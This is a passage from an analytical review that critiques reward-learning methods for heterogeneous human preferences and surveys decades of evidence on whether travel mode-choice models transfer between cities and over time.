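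| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The lognormal version did better in all six cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version was significantly better in two cases and significantly worse in both Anthropic HH cases. The judge was another language model, so we can't tell from these figures whether any particular group of people got answers closer to what they wanted.

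Imai and colleagues tested their method against human labels from PRISM. It widened the average gap in log-probability between the answers people preferred and those they rejected, for every demographic group they examined. This is encouraging, but the measure depends on scale. If a model already assigns higher log-probability to the preferred answers on average, stretching all its differences widens the gap without correcting any mistakes. Accuracy by group would be more convincing.

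A random scale also can't represent disagreement about which answer is better. The multiplier is always positive, so raters can differ only in how strongly they respond, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. In the example of the 70% and the 30%, the model can only treat the minority's choices as mistakes. It also draws a new multiplier for every comparison, so it doesn't link labels from the same rater. The method replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches certainty more slowly, which may help just by making training less sensitive to labels that contradict the model.

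The estimated spread of the multiplier shrank quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed larger on PRISM and Community Alignment. Imai and colleagues interpret this spread as a measure of how much preference strength varies in each dataset. That interpretation is doubtful. Hess and Rose warn against this inference because variation that a model attributes to scale may be variation in taste that the model has no other way to represent.

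### When scale depends on the rater

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead makes scale depend on known characteristics of the rater, such as age, education, location and familiarity with chatbots. In this model, all raters share one reward, a weighted sum of 2,048 features that a language model computes from the text. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a similar model in economics, the heteroscedastic logit, for groups with the same tastes but different amounts of error.

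The reward and the raters' scales still can't be determined separately, because doubling the reward and halving everyone's scale would leave the predicted choices the same. Liu and colleagues solve this by fixing the coefficient of one rater characteristic and estimating the rest relative to it. Their algorithm then alternates between improving the reward and improving the scales, holding the other constant each time. Raters with a higher scale have more influence on the reward. This is an exception to the rule that correcting scale can't improve accuracy, because using different multipliers for different raters during training can change the reward itself.

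Liu and colleagues applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. They call the scale "rationality" and say that a higher value means more reliable judgements. Relative to the baseline group, the scale was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55 to 64, 0.16 higher for those in the United States, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 higher for those fluent in English.

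That name makes sense only if one reward is correct for everybody. A group that consistently wants something else will agree with the shared reward less often, so the model will give it a low scale even though the difference is one of taste. If Americans' preferences dominate the shared reward, for example, Americans will look more rational. Hess and Rose exempt models of this kind from their main criticism but warn that differences in taste can affect the estimated scale. Liu and colleagues could check for this with Swait and Louviere's test, by fitting a separate reward for each group and seeing how much better it predicts than a shared reward with different scales.

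The reported precision is also doubtful. The 95% interval for the 55-to-64 group is 0.277 to 0.289, but the calculation treats all comparisons as independent. Each rater contributed about 28 on average, so a careful or unusual rater affects many comparisons, and the real uncertainty must be larger.

Liu and colleagues also used their estimates of uncertainty to pick the best of up to 128 answers, choosing the one with the highest lower bound on its reward instead of the highest estimated reward. A separate reward model scored the cautious choice higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a few per cent at most. Both methods used the same reward, so the result is evidence for caution in choosing answers, but it doesn't test whether letting scale vary between raters produced a better reward.

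### What response times add

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the time raters take to choose, as well as their choices, to try to recover the average utility of a group whose members are anonymous and choose only once each.

Even with unlimited data, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers roughly by how often they would win comparisons (the Borda rule), not by their average value to raters. It therefore gives little extra credit for strong preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X by two points on a log-odds scale and 40% prefer Y by four. Overall, raters choose X 54% of the time, so the model scores X higher, even though Y is better on average by 0.4 points.

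Echenique and colleagues assume that people decide by drift-diffusion. Evidence builds up in a random walk that drifts towards the better answer, faster if the difference in utility is larger, and the person chooses when the walk reaches one of two boundaries. More cautious people have more distant boundaries. If we ignore response times, this process gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with the boundary distance acting as the scale. Response times add information, because a person whose preference is half as strong as another's and who is twice as cautious makes the same choices but takes four times as long on average.

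Their estimator counts each choice as plus or minus one, gives faster choices more weight, and averages the results. They work out the boundary from how rare very fast responses are. They prove that the estimate approaches the true average as the number of raters grows. In simulations, the estimator's error kept shrinking, while the Bradley-Terry model's error levelled off.

They also tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. The goal was to estimate the average weights people put on money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the direction of their estimate was less than four degrees from the target. The simpler Bradley-Terry model was already close, at between six and seven degrees. The target itself was an average of each person's Bradley-Terry coefficients, which still combine scale with taste, so people who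 chose consistently counted for more.

Nobody has yet tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, and standard datasets don't record response times. Raters comparing two long answers probably spend most of their time reading, and reading time is a weak indicator of how strongly they prefer one answer. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for such delays, but it would have to account for reading times that vary by person and prompt.

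The more basic assumption is that all raters share the same boundary, which, as Echenique and colleagues note, amounts to assuming that they share the same scale. If older raters are more cautious than younger ones, the method may misjudge how much each group cares. Response times also don't correct for who was asked. If 80% of the pool is young, the method yields the average utility for that mix, and a developer who wants the average for another population still has to know the raters' ages.

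## Do travel choice models transfer from one place to another?

In the 1970s, many planners expected a well-built model of individual choice to work in any city. The models they wanted to replace related the number of trips between two zones of a city to average income, car ownership and travel time. These averages depend on where planners draw the zone boundaries. A zone in which half the households own two cars and half own none has the same average car ownership as a zone in which every household owns one, but the first will probably produce more bus trips. A model of individual choice avoids this problem because it makes a separate prediction for each household, which the analyst then adds up.

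*Temporal transferability of mode-destination choice models* (Fox, 2015) cites a 1977 article in which Ben-Akiva and Atherton named transfer from one urban area to any other as a major advantage of the new travel choice models, but called this a hypothesis in the next sentence. Ben-Akiva was more careful in *Passenger travel demand forecasting*, a conference paper from the same period. He wrote only that the models "potentially have better transferability properties", although he also reported "remarkably similar estimates" of coefficients from widely different urban areas.

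The argument about zones was sound, but it addressed only one reason a model might fail in a new city. It did not address differences between cities in people's tastes or in how comfortable the buses are. It also had little evidence at first. Fox found that, of the early papers claiming an advantage over zone-based models, only Watson and Westin (1975) demonstrated it with data.

### Same variables, opposite results

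The optimism rested largely on a test that Atherton and Ben-Akiva published in 1976. They used 1968 data from Washington, D.C. to fit a model of whether commuters drive alone, share a car or take public transport. They then applied it to 1963 data from New Bedford, Massachusetts, and 1967 data from Los Angeles. The model passed the statistical test of equal parameters in both places and predicted well. According to the National Academies' *Travel Demand Forecasting* (2012), a handbook for US planners, adjusting the model with local data made little difference.

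Two years later, Talvitie and Kirshner (1978), in *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers in Modeling the Choice*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same variables. They compared Washington, Minneapolis-St. Paul and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they had surveys from before and after the BART railway opened. They firmly rejected equal parameters between regions. Within regions, they compared urban with suburban trips, trips to the centre with other trips, and random subsamples with each other. In these tests, they rejected equal parameters more often than they accepted them. They concluded that coefficients did not seem to transfer within a region, between regions or over time, but called their findings "occasionally contradictory".

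The failure may reflect differences in the data as much as differences among the commuters. The travel times came from computer models of each region's roads and bus routes, and Talvitie and Kirshner suspected that differences in how analysts had coded these networks affected the results. If analysts count the walk from the car park in only one of two cities, the coefficients will differ even if the commuters behave identically. The researchers who prepared the data had also used different rules to discard extreme observations. Talvitie and Kirshner found that these outliers had no statistically significant effect on the coefficients overall but could change some of the estimates substantially.

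Fox adds that the constants accounted for 60% to 80% of these models' explanatory power. The models therefore mostly explained how popular each option was on average, which is a weak basis for predicting choices in a city with different buses.

### Later tests between and within cities

Later researchers still checked whether a borrowed model's parameters matched, but they paid more attention to how well it predicted. The table combines results from the National Academies' review and from Fox's.

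| Transfer | Options | Equal parameters? | Predictions of the borrowed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six corridors in the Edinburgh-Glasgow area (1975) | Car, train | 8 passes, 6 failures | Good among the three corridors with one end in a city centre |
| Washington to New Bedford and Los Angeles (1976) | Drive alone, share, public transport | Yes | Good |
| Three sectors of Washington (1982) | Drive alone, share, public transport | No | Close to 80% of the local models' information |
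| Two suburban areas of Sydney (1982) | Car, rail | No | Adequate for overall shares |
| North and south Baltimore (1983) | Drive alone, share, public transport | No | Poor |
| Winnipeg and other Canadian cities (1986) | Drive alone, share, public transport, walk or other | Yes for Edmonton and Calgary, no for Toronto and Ottawa | Not the focus of the test |
| Eastern and western Canada, trips between cities (1991) | Intercity modes | 7 of 8 comparisons failed | 50% to 93% of the local models' information, after updating |

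In Koppelman and Wilmot's 1982 study of Washington, the equality test failed for all three pairs of city sectors, even though the commuters were similar. They were all their household's main earner, all worked in the central business district, and were divided only by the part of the city they lived in. The model also included income, vehicles per driver, the number of workers in the household and whether the commuter worked for the government. Despite the failed tests, the borrowed models kept close to 80% of the information and predicted the overall shares well. Koppelman and Wilmot concluded that planners should weigh a failed test against the size of error they can accept.

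They also pointed out that usefulness, unlike equality, can hold in only one direction. Suppose incomes vary widely in one city and hardly at all in another. A model estimated in the first city can capture how income affects choices and be applied in the second. A model estimated in the second is based on too little variation in income to measure this effect well, and could do badly in the first.

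Galbraith and Hensher found that in Sydney, a model with travel cost divided by income transferred better than one with cost alone. This makes sense if a dollar matters less to richer commuters, since the coefficient on cost alone then depends on how rich the original sample was. They also insisted that both areas use the same questionnaires, sampling methods and definitions, because otherwise differences in measurement can't be distinguished from differences in behaviour.

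Distance was a poor guide to how well models transferred. Models transferred less well between the two halves of Baltimore than between parts of Washington or parts of Minneapolis-St. Paul, although each transfer was within a single urban area. In Canada, McComb used one national survey and one set of variables for ten cities, which makes differences in measurement much less of a concern. The Winnipeg model's coefficients matched those of cities with a similar size, population and transport system, but not those of very different cities.

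By the mid-1980s, the evidence no longer supported the hope that models of individual choice would transfer generally. Fox concludes that models transfer between places in some cases but in many others do not. The National Academies call the findings mixed and add that almost all the work on how people choose a mode of transport concerns commuting. They did not intend their review to discourage borrowing models, since many places have too little data to do anything else.

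### Motorcycles, shared vehicles and daily activities

Nearly all the early tests took place in rich countries. One exception, *Spatial Transferability and Updating Analysis of Mode Choice Models in Developing Countries* (Santoso and Tsunokawa, 2005), took a model of how commuters in urban Ho Chi Minh City chose between walking, cycling and motorcycling, and applied it to the suburbs. Santoso and Tsunokawa advise against using the model unchanged, because its coefficients could not account for unmeasured differences between the modes. Updating the constants helped only a little, but updating the scale as well helped a lot, so the unmeasured part of people's choices seems to have differed in spread as well as on average. A later comparison of Bangkok and Manila also rejected transfer. Fox notes that the model left out travel cost, so the failure is little evidence about whether people in the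 two cities value money and time differently.

Borrowing a model is especially attractive for a new kind of transport, because few cities have data on it. In *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models*, Kavta, Bösehans and colleagues (2024) took models of demand in Amsterdam for shared electric vehicles parked together at neighbourhood hubs, and applied them to Manchester. They compared ordinary and mixed logit models under four transfer procedures. A mixed logit with a new scale and new constants did best. Rescaling mainly improved the fit to individual choices, and new constants mainly improved the predicted share of each mode. Evidently neither the scale nor the constants had transferred unchanged.

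In *Spatial Transferability of a Daily Activity Type and Duration MDCEV Model*, Nohekhan, Samimi and Zahedian (2022) modeled how people divide 24 hours among ten activities, such as work, shopping and staying at home. Unlike a logit model of a single choice, their model lets a person choose several activities and a duration for each. They fitted it to a 1999 survey of 42,969 people in Shiraz, Iran, and applied it to a 1994 survey of 61,036 people in Mashhad, which is far more data than most studies had. One research team had run both surveys with similar methods.

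Almost 80% of the coefficients differed significantly between the Shiraz and Mashhad models. Used unchanged on Mashhad residents left out of the fitting, the Shiraz model had a transfer index of 0.56, with a constants-only model as the reference. If everyone were ten years older and car ownership were 50% higher, the Mashhad model predicts that the average Mashhad resident would shop for 23 minutes a day, while the Shiraz model predicts nine. The five years between the surveys may explain some of these differences.

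The count of differing coefficients overstates the problem, however, because a coefficient's size and sign depend on the category it is measured against. Anyone comparing coefficients one by one has to check that category. Measured against a leftover category called "other", the coefficient of cars per person on time at work is −0.53 in Shiraz and +0.54 in Mashhad. Measured against staying at home, it is +0.53 in Shiraz and +0.54 in Mashhad. The effect on shopping does differ when measured against staying at home, at 0.10 in Shiraz and 0.73 in Mashhad.

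A US study found nearly the reverse of the Iranian result. It compared four regions in California and two in Florida, and except in Tampa, over 80% of coefficients did not differ significantly from those of a model that pooled all six. According to a later National Academies report, small samples limited what the researchers could conclude. Since the Iranian samples were much larger, the two 80% figures are weak evidence about whether Iranian cities are less alike than American ones.

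Nohekhan and colleagues also review a 2018 test by Tang and colleagues, who used neural networks, the kind of model closest in form to a reward model. They trained a network to predict transport choices in each of five regions around Washington and Baltimore. A network worked unchanged in another region if the two were very similar, but it had to be adapted if they differed significantly. On this evidence, using a neural network instead of a short formula does not remove the need for the places to be similar.

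Some practitioners are more confident than the researchers. In *The right place at the right time* (2022), the Australian consultancy VLC describes building models of Adelaide and Perth from its Brisbane model, and of Canberra and Hobart from its Melbourne model, with little recalibration. It could produce a model in under three months that met national guidelines for matching traffic in most cases. It also moved a model from San Francisco to Brisbane and found the fit far better than expected. However, VLC has an interest in the outcome because it sells such models, and matching traffic totals is a weak test of transfer.

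VLC fairly points out that planners are inconsistent when they refuse to borrow a model from another city but routinely apply their own to a year decades away. But a transfer between cities is easier to check than a forecast that far ahead, so planners have less excuse for not checking it.

### Which parameters carry over

Sensitivity to time and cost has generally transferred better than the constants have. Fox reports that the time and cost coefficients transferred especially well from Washington to New Bedford and Los Angeles. In the six American regions, few of these coefficients that the researchers could estimate differed significantly, but the samples were small, so this is weak support.

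A Dutch study gives better evidence on the ratio of the time and cost coefficients. In 1985, Gunn, Ben-Akiva and Bradley took a model of shopping and personal business trips in the Rotterdam and The Hague area and applied it to Utrecht. They gave it new constants and multiplied its other coefficients by a common factor. The adjusted model performed nearly as well as a local one. A common factor leaves the ratios between coefficients unchanged, so people in the two areas must have traded time against money in roughly the same way.

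This tendency has clear exceptions. In 2005 Gunn and Fox found that the coefficients for car, walking and cycling needed a significantly different multiplier from those for public transport, so a minute on the bus did not keep the same weight relative to a minute in the car. The Sydney result also suggests that a value of time in dollars should not transfer between cities with very different incomes. A planner who borrows a value of 20 cents a minute for a city where people earn a tenth as much will greatly overestimate what people there would pay for a faster train.

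The constants are less likely to transfer because they include the effects of unmeasured factors such as climate, comfort and reliability. In the earlier example of a commuter choosing between car, bus and rail, the bus constant was −1.0. A second city might have the same travel times, prices and tastes, but buses so much more pleasant and punctual that the right constant there is −0.2.

| Bus share in the second city | Borrowed constant (−1.0) | Correct constant (−0.2) |
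|---|---|---|
| Today | 18% | 33% |
| After the bus becomes ten minutes faster | 27% | 45% |
| Gain | 9 points | 12 points |

The borrowed model predicts little more than half the true number of bus passengers. It also underestimates the gain from a faster bus, even though its time coefficient is exactly right. Both versions predict that the odds of taking the bus rise by 65%, but the same rise in odds brings in more passengers when the starting share is 33% than when it is 18%. An incorrect constant can therefore make forecasts wrong both for how many people take the bus now and for how they respond to a change.

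At 0.05 units of utility a minute, an error of 0.8 in the constant has the same effect as an error of 16 minutes in the length of the bus trip, which few planners would accept in a timetable.

Such failures are easy to fix if the planner has local passenger counts. In Baltimore, for instance, adjusting the constants to match the observed shares greatly improved the predictions. Without local data, the planner has to decide in advance whether the constants are likely to be right.

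### Daly's three conditions

Andrew Daly replaced the general claim of transferability with three conditions in 1985, which Fox gives as questions:

- Relevance: does the original model give any information about travel behaviour in the new area?
- Validity: is the specification of the model acceptable for the new area?
- Appropriateness: is it appropriate to use the transferred model there?

The third question is nearly circular as worded, but it becomes useful if we read it as a question about what the forecast is for and what the alternatives to borrowing a model are. For example, a model can be good enough to estimate how many people would stop driving if parking cost more, while the same model is useless for planning a tram.

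Even between the same two cities, how well a model transfers can depend on the purpose of the trip. Daly moved models from Grenoble to Nantes, with new constants and a new scale. The transfer succeeded for trips to work but gave mediocre results for trips to school or university.

McComb's Winnipeg model is a good test case because it failed to match Toronto. The model is still relevant to Toronto because commuters in both cities answered the same national survey and weighed the same kinds of costs and travel times. Knowing what Winnipeg's commuters chose is surely better than having no information about Toronto's choices.

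The model's validity is doubtful because it treats public transport as one option with one constant, although it accounts for differences in income, age, sex, trip distance and whether people start work at peak times. In Winnipeg, public transport meant the bus, while in Toronto it also included the subway, streetcars and commuter trains. If people prefer a subway to a bus that takes just as long, a constant from Winnipeg cannot reflect that. McComb's test does not show that this caused the mismatch, and parking or crowding could have contributed.

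Whether a borrowed model is appropriate depends on its use. The Winnipeg model might have been good enough for a rough estimate of how Toronto's commuters would respond to higher fuel prices, but not for planning a subway extension, since nobody in the Winnipeg data had ever had a subway to choose. Toronto soon had little reason to borrow a model anyway, because in 1986 its planners interviewed more than 61,000 households, enough to fit a detailed model of their own.

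### Similar in what respect?

If a city has no data of its own, the National Academies advise borrowing a model from a city with similar household sizes, car ownership, employment, incomes and population density. Similarity matters less for attributes the model already includes. If the model includes income, for example, the planner enters local incomes and the predictions adjust. The planner can't adjust for attributes the model leaves out, which stay fixed at their original city's levels in the constants and the random error.

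Suppose a planner must choose between models from two cities. The first city matches the planner's own in income, density and travel times, but it is flat and dry with punctual buses, while the planner's city is hilly and wet with buses that are often late. The second city is richer and more spread out, but its hills, weather and buses are like those in the planner's city. If both models account well for income and travel time, the second city's model is the better choice, even though the first city looks more similar in a census table.

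The early Scottish results fit this explanation. Watson and Westin's model contained travel times, costs and a constant, but no variable for parking or for who was travelling, so it could work only where these were alike. It transferred among corridors with one end in a city centre, where parking is usually difficult and stations are close. It failed for trips between suburbs and outlying places, which have less in common.

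Whether an attribute such as income is omitted depends on the model, and the National Academies' list makes most sense for simple models that leave such attributes out. The list can also help indirectly, since dense cities tend to have scarce parking and frequent buses whether or not anyone measured them. Koppelman and Wilmot (1986) found in *The effect of omission of variables on choice model transferability* that adding relevant variables improves transfer, so the two cities have to be alike in fewer respects.

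A model can transfer poorly even when it includes the relevant variable. If nobody in the original city travels for more than 40 minutes, the model's predictions for 90-minute trips are extrapolations. An omitted attribute can also distort the coefficients of measured attributes. If faster trains in the original city are also more punctual, the time coefficient will include some of the value of punctuality, and it will be too large for a city where fast trains are often late.

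Santoso and Tsunokawa ask planners to understand the transport system in both places before deciding whether each variable can transfer. For a bus model, this means finding out how late the buses run, how crowded they are and whether people feel safe at the stops. Planners also need to check how each city's analysts measured walking and waiting times, because differences in method can also affect the coefficients.

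## Do travel choice models stay valid over the years?

Fox and Hess looked in 2010 for evidence that travel choice models stay valid over a thirty-year forecast, and found only six studies that compared models from two surveys of the same area. Researchers judged the models transferable in four of the six. But five of the studies covered only commuting, and four spanned seven years or less. Only Badoe and Miller's test in Toronto, at 22 years, came near the length of such a forecast. The wider review also included models of how many trips people make, and half of its 18 studies dated from the 1970s.

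### Four early tests

The table gives time and cost coefficients that Fox collected from four of these studies. The studies measured cost in different ways, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Place | Years | Time coefficient | Cost coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1972, 1975 | −0.064, then −0.047 (car) | −0.028, then −0.027 |
| Tel Aviv | 1972, 1976 | −0.033, then −0.030 | −0.0010, then −0.0008 |
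| Netherlands | 1982, 1995 | −0.053, then −0.054 (car) | −0.78, then −0.76 |
| Helsinki | 1981, 1988 | −0.021, then −0.020 | −0.70, then −1.97 |

The opening of San Francisco's BART railway in the early 1970s allowed a rare test of travel choice models. Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he wanted an "acid test" of his models and set out to forecast demand for BART before it opened. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977) describes how analysts used models developed before BART to predict travel after it opened, then compared the predictions with what people did.

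Kenneth Train fitted a model of commuting to surveys from before and after the opening. None of the time and cost coefficients changed by more than chance could explain, but this is limited evidence of stability because the estimates were imprecise. The coefficient for time in a car fell by 27%, with standard errors compatible with anything from a rise of about 25% to a fall of 80%. The forecasts of public transport use were poor, which Fox and Hess attribute to the input data. The analysts had little information about the new service and used wrong walking times.

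In Tel Aviv, Silman found that the time coefficients were especially stable between 1972 and 1976, though the one for time spent in a vehicle was not significantly different from zero in either year. The effect of car ownership grew, with each car in the household adding 2.6 to the utility of driving in 1972 and 4.5 in 1976. The 1972 model still predicted the shares of drivers and bus passengers well, but it predicted far too many car passengers.

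Over the 13 years covered by Gunn's Dutch study, the commuting coefficients for cost, car time and walking to public transport stayed within 3% of their 1982 values, but the coefficient for time on board public transport shrank by more than half, from −0.044 to −0.019. A planner still using the 1982 model could have relied on it to estimate the effect of faster roads but would have overestimated the effect of faster trains.

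The clearest failure comes from Helsinki, where Karasmaa and Pursula estimated four coefficients for the quality and price of a trip, and only the one for travel time stayed stable. Over seven years, sensitivity to cost relative to income and the dislike of changing vehicles both nearly tripled, while the coefficient for walking distance rose by 14%. Less noisy choices would have raised all four coefficients by the same proportion, so a change of scale cannot be the whole explanation. The two surveys imply that the value of an hour of travel time, as a share of income, fell by two-thirds. Differences in measurement may account for some of this drop, which is large for seven years.

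### Twenty years in Toronto, fifteen in Sydney

*Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice* (Fox, Daly and colleagues, 2014) covers a longer period, using surveys of commuters in the Toronto and Hamilton area from 1986, 1996, 2001 and 2006. Fox's thesis contains the final version of the analysis. The models predict both how commuters travel and which part of the region they travel to. Each survey supplied between 50,000 and 76,000 trips, and with samples this large, every transfer failed the test of equal parameters by a factor of more than fifty.

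The transfer indices are more informative. The ones below are for a version of the model that accounts for car ownership. The reference model reproduces the share and average distance of each mode, so it is harder to outperform than a model that reproduces only market shares.

| Year of the model | Index for 1996 | Index for 2001 | Index for 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1996 | | 0.78 | 0.57 |
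| 2001 | | | 0.73 |

The 20-year-old model predicted 2006 travel choices better than the ten- and five-year-old models. The thesis found no trend of declining transferability over periods of five to twenty years, whereas Fox and colleagues wrote in 2014 that transferability generally declines as the period gets longer.

The cost coefficients suggest why. The model includes both cost in dollars and its logarithm. The coefficient for the logarithm went from −0.36 in 1986 to −0.58 in 1996 and back to −0.34 in 2006, so in this respect the commuters of 2006 resembled those of 1986 more than those of 1996. The coefficients for time in a car and on public transport stayed within about 10% of their 1986 values.

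The 1986 model predicted the direction of change correctly but overestimated the shift from public transport to cars. The public transport share fell from 20.3% in 1986 to 12.7% in 2006, while the model predicted 9.4%, about a quarter too low. It predicted a 77.2% share for drivers, and the actual share was 76.0%. It also underestimated how much farther people would commute. The average round trip grew from 30.6 km in 1986 to 36.5 km in 1996, while the model predicted 33.2 km.

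Some predicted responses to change got worse with age. When Fox made driving slower in both models, the 1986 model's predicted response was 91% as strong as the local model's in 1996 but only 70% as strong in 2006. Its predicted response to slower public transport was within 4% of the local model's in both years.

In Sydney, Fox used a 1991 model to predict travel in 2006. The index was 0.87 for commuting, but this model also predicted too much driving, at 68.4% of commuters when the actual share was 65.1%. Fuel costs rose by 84% over the period. Fox suggests that models fitted to a single year may underestimate how people respond to rising costs over time, or that congestion and parking problems may have limited driving.

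Toronto's constants give some support to the second explanation. In the version with car ownership, the constant for working in the central business district fell from 0.52 in 1986 to −0.13 in 2006, which is equivalent to adding 15 minutes to a driver's trip. The extra constant for public transport trips to the same destinations rose by more than this one fell. The district therefore lost appeal for drivers but not for public transport users, as one would expect if parking there had become harder.

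For trips other than commuting, Sydney's index was lower, at 0.74. Other studies also found less stability outside commuting. Gunn's Dutch coefficients for time and cost changed by an average of 21% for commuting, 47% for shopping and 64% for social and recreational trips. In New York, a model of how often people travel passed a test of equal parameters over about 12 years for commuting but failed it for shopping. Since most of the early tests covered only commuting, they probably make travel models in general look more durable than they are.

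Some of the apparent ageing in Sydney comes from a change in how trips were measured. Between the two surveys, the city's planners increased the number of zones on their map from 845 to 2,277, which changed the calculated distances and travel times, especially for short trips. The average round trip for purposes other than commuting dropped from 16.1 to 11.9 km, and Fox attributes at least part of this drop to the new map.

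### Thirty years of drift in Nagoya

Sanko's four surveys of commuters in the Nagoya area show drift over a longer period. Trains are the baseline for the constants in the table.

| | 1971 | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus share | 21% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| Car share | 51% | 63% | 68% | 72% |
| Bus constant | 0.13 | −0.39 | −0.64 | −1.03 |
| Car constant | −1.15 | −0.65 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
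| Travel time, per hour | −0.61 | −1.81 | −1.59 | −2.60 |

The constants shifted steadily in favour of the car and against the bus. The time coefficient tripled in the first decade, fell slightly in the second and rose by almost two-thirds in the third. A planner who extended the 1971–1981 trend would have expected a time coefficient of about −3.0 in 1991, nearly twice the actual figure.

The car constant is easy to misread. Sanko's model has separate terms for men, for people aged 20 or over and for trips to, from or within Nagoya City, so the constant by itself describes a woman under 20 commuting outside the city. Very few commuters fit that description. Adding up the relevant terms gives the car's advantage over an equally fast train for more typical people:

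| Commuter aged 20 to 64 | 1971 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, outside Nagoya City | −0.25 | 1.07 |
| Man, outside Nagoya City | 1.14 | 1.94 |
| Woman, to, from or within Nagoya City | −1.37 | −1.14 |
| Man, to, from or within Nagoya City | 0.02 | −0.27 |

Most of the shift towards the car happened outside the city, and it was largest among women. Men travelling to or from the city shifted slightly away from the car. Sanko suggests that congestion and investment in other transport discouraged driving there. The city's subway grew from 28 km in 1970 to 78 km in 2000.

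Some of this drift comes from what the model omits rather than from changing tastes. The model leaves out travel cost, because Japanese employers usually pay for commuting, and it leaves out car ownership. When more households buy cars, the effect can appear only in the model's other terms, mainly the car constant. Fox excluded Nagoya from his averages across studies because he thought these omissions had badly biased the constants. The surveys are still a good example of how a simple model drifts when something it doesn't measure changes for thirty years.

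### A wrong model or wrong inputs?

In the early 1970s, planners in Sydney forecast travel for about 2000. Milthorpe later compared their assumptions with what happened between 1971 and 2001.

| Change, 1971 to 2001 | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +55% | +35% |
| Workforce | +47% | +40% |
| Vehicles | +149% | +123% |
| Household size | −10% | −17% |

The planners expected about 15% more people than Sydney had in 2001. Even a perfect model of individual behaviour would have predicted too much traffic from these inputs. The forecast of how people travel might have been less wrong, because the errors in population and vehicles partly cancel. The planners' figures implied that vehicles per person would rise by 61%, and the actual rise was 65%.

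Rerunning the old model with the correct inputs would have shown how much of the error came from the model itself. Milthorpe wanted to do this but couldn't, because the detailed coding of the old model was no longer available. Planners who want to learn from their forecasts should archive a working copy of the model along with its predictions.

The Toronto and Nagoya tests are fair tests of the old models because they use the later year's actual travel times and population, but a real forecaster has to guess those figures. The 1986 Toronto model achieved an index of 0.81 for 2006 with the correct inputs, and a forecast made in 1986 from guessed inputs could have been much worse.

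### Which coefficients age fastest?

Fox compared the percentage changes in different kinds of coefficient. The averages below cover seven earlier studies and his own most detailed models without separate cost terms for each income group.

| Coefficients | Seven earlier studies | Toronto, commuting, 1986–2006 | Sydney, commuting, 1991–2006 | Sydney, other trips, 1991–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and service | 59% | 11% | 15% | 42% |
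| Cost | 71% | 37% | 24% | 38% |
| Traveller's characteristics | 56% | 42% | 38% | 49% |
| Constants | 110% | 276% | 90% | 353% |

The constants changed fastest in every column, but the size of the gap is misleading because a small change in a constant close to zero is a huge percentage. In the Toronto model with car ownership, the constant for walking went from −0.17 to 0.55, a change of more than 400%, while the constant for car passengers went from −4.73 to −4.50, or 5%. The first change is about eighty times the second as a percentage, but only about three times the second in units of utility.

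For commuting, cost coefficients went out of date faster than time coefficients, partly because a dollar predictably matters less to people as they get richer. Fox therefore assumes that the value of time grows in proportion to real income, and reduces the old cost coefficients accordingly. Under this assumption, a commuter who would have paid $12 to save an hour will pay $15.60 if real incomes rise by 30%. In a Swedish study, Börjesson found that income growth explained the entire fall in the cost coefficient between 1994 and 2007, while the time coefficient was stable.

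The correction improved four of six transfers between Toronto surveys but worsened the fit of the other two, which were between 1996 and 2006 in each direction. The table shows the changes for Toronto and Sydney that remained after Fox applied the correction, so his models were better suited to forecasting the effects of a faster train than those of a higher fare.

The ranking has exceptions. In York Region, next to Toronto, Forsey and colleagues found that the coefficient for walking time went from −0.007 to −0.044 between 2001 and 2006, while the constants changed by only about 10% on average. The 2001 model still predicted the 2006 shares well.

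### Years or circumstances?

Older models predicted worse in some studies but not in others. They did in Nagoya, and so did older models of where Toronto's commuters work. Elmi and colleagues predicted 1996 destinations with an index of up to 0.97 from a 1986 model and 0.84 from a 1964 model. But Fox's Toronto models showed no such pattern, and the Dutch coefficients were more stable over 13 years than Helsinki's were over seven.

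Large changes in circumstances don't necessarily harm a model either, if its variables capture them. Parody's model predicted well how commuting would change at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst when free buses were introduced and parking charges rose sharply. Ben-Akiva and Atherton predicted the effect of new priority lanes on a highway near Washington similarly well. A Toronto model of trip numbers predicted well from 1956 to 1964, although the population grew by a third and the number of cars by 45%. The tests other than Toronto's covered only a few years, so they provide little evidence about slow changes in taste.

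Models seem to lose accuracy over time because of changes they leave out. Nagoya's car constant followed Japan's GDP per person more closely than it followed the year. The constant rose by 0.51, 0.95 and 0.26 in successive decades, while GDP per person grew by 0.66, 1.15 and 0.21 million yen. When Sanko let coefficients vary with either the year or GDP per person, the year-based models forecast 2001 poorly and the GDP-based models did better. However, the bus constant and the time coefficient followed GDP much less closely, and three decades in one city are too few to establish a general rule.

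No study here compares how well elapsed time and changed circumstances predict a model's failure across many cities. The available evidence suggests that changes the model doesn't measure are the better predictor, and that its age matters mainly because such changes accumulate. A five-year-old model of a city that has since lost most of its parking may need replacing sooner than a fifteen-year-old model of a city where little has changed.

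## Does a more detailed choice model transfer better?

If choice models fail in new places or later years mainly because they omit relevant variables, a model with income, car ownership and parking should transfer better than one with only travel time and cost. But each added variable also gives the model another way to fit peculiarities of the original survey that won't recur elsewhere. Whether added detail improves transfer depends on which effect is larger in practice.

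### Same tastes, three time coefficients

Suppose commuters in three cities have identical tastes. Each minute on public transport costs them 0.05 units of utility, and each change of vehicle costs 0.6:

utility = −0.05 × minutes − 0.6 × changes

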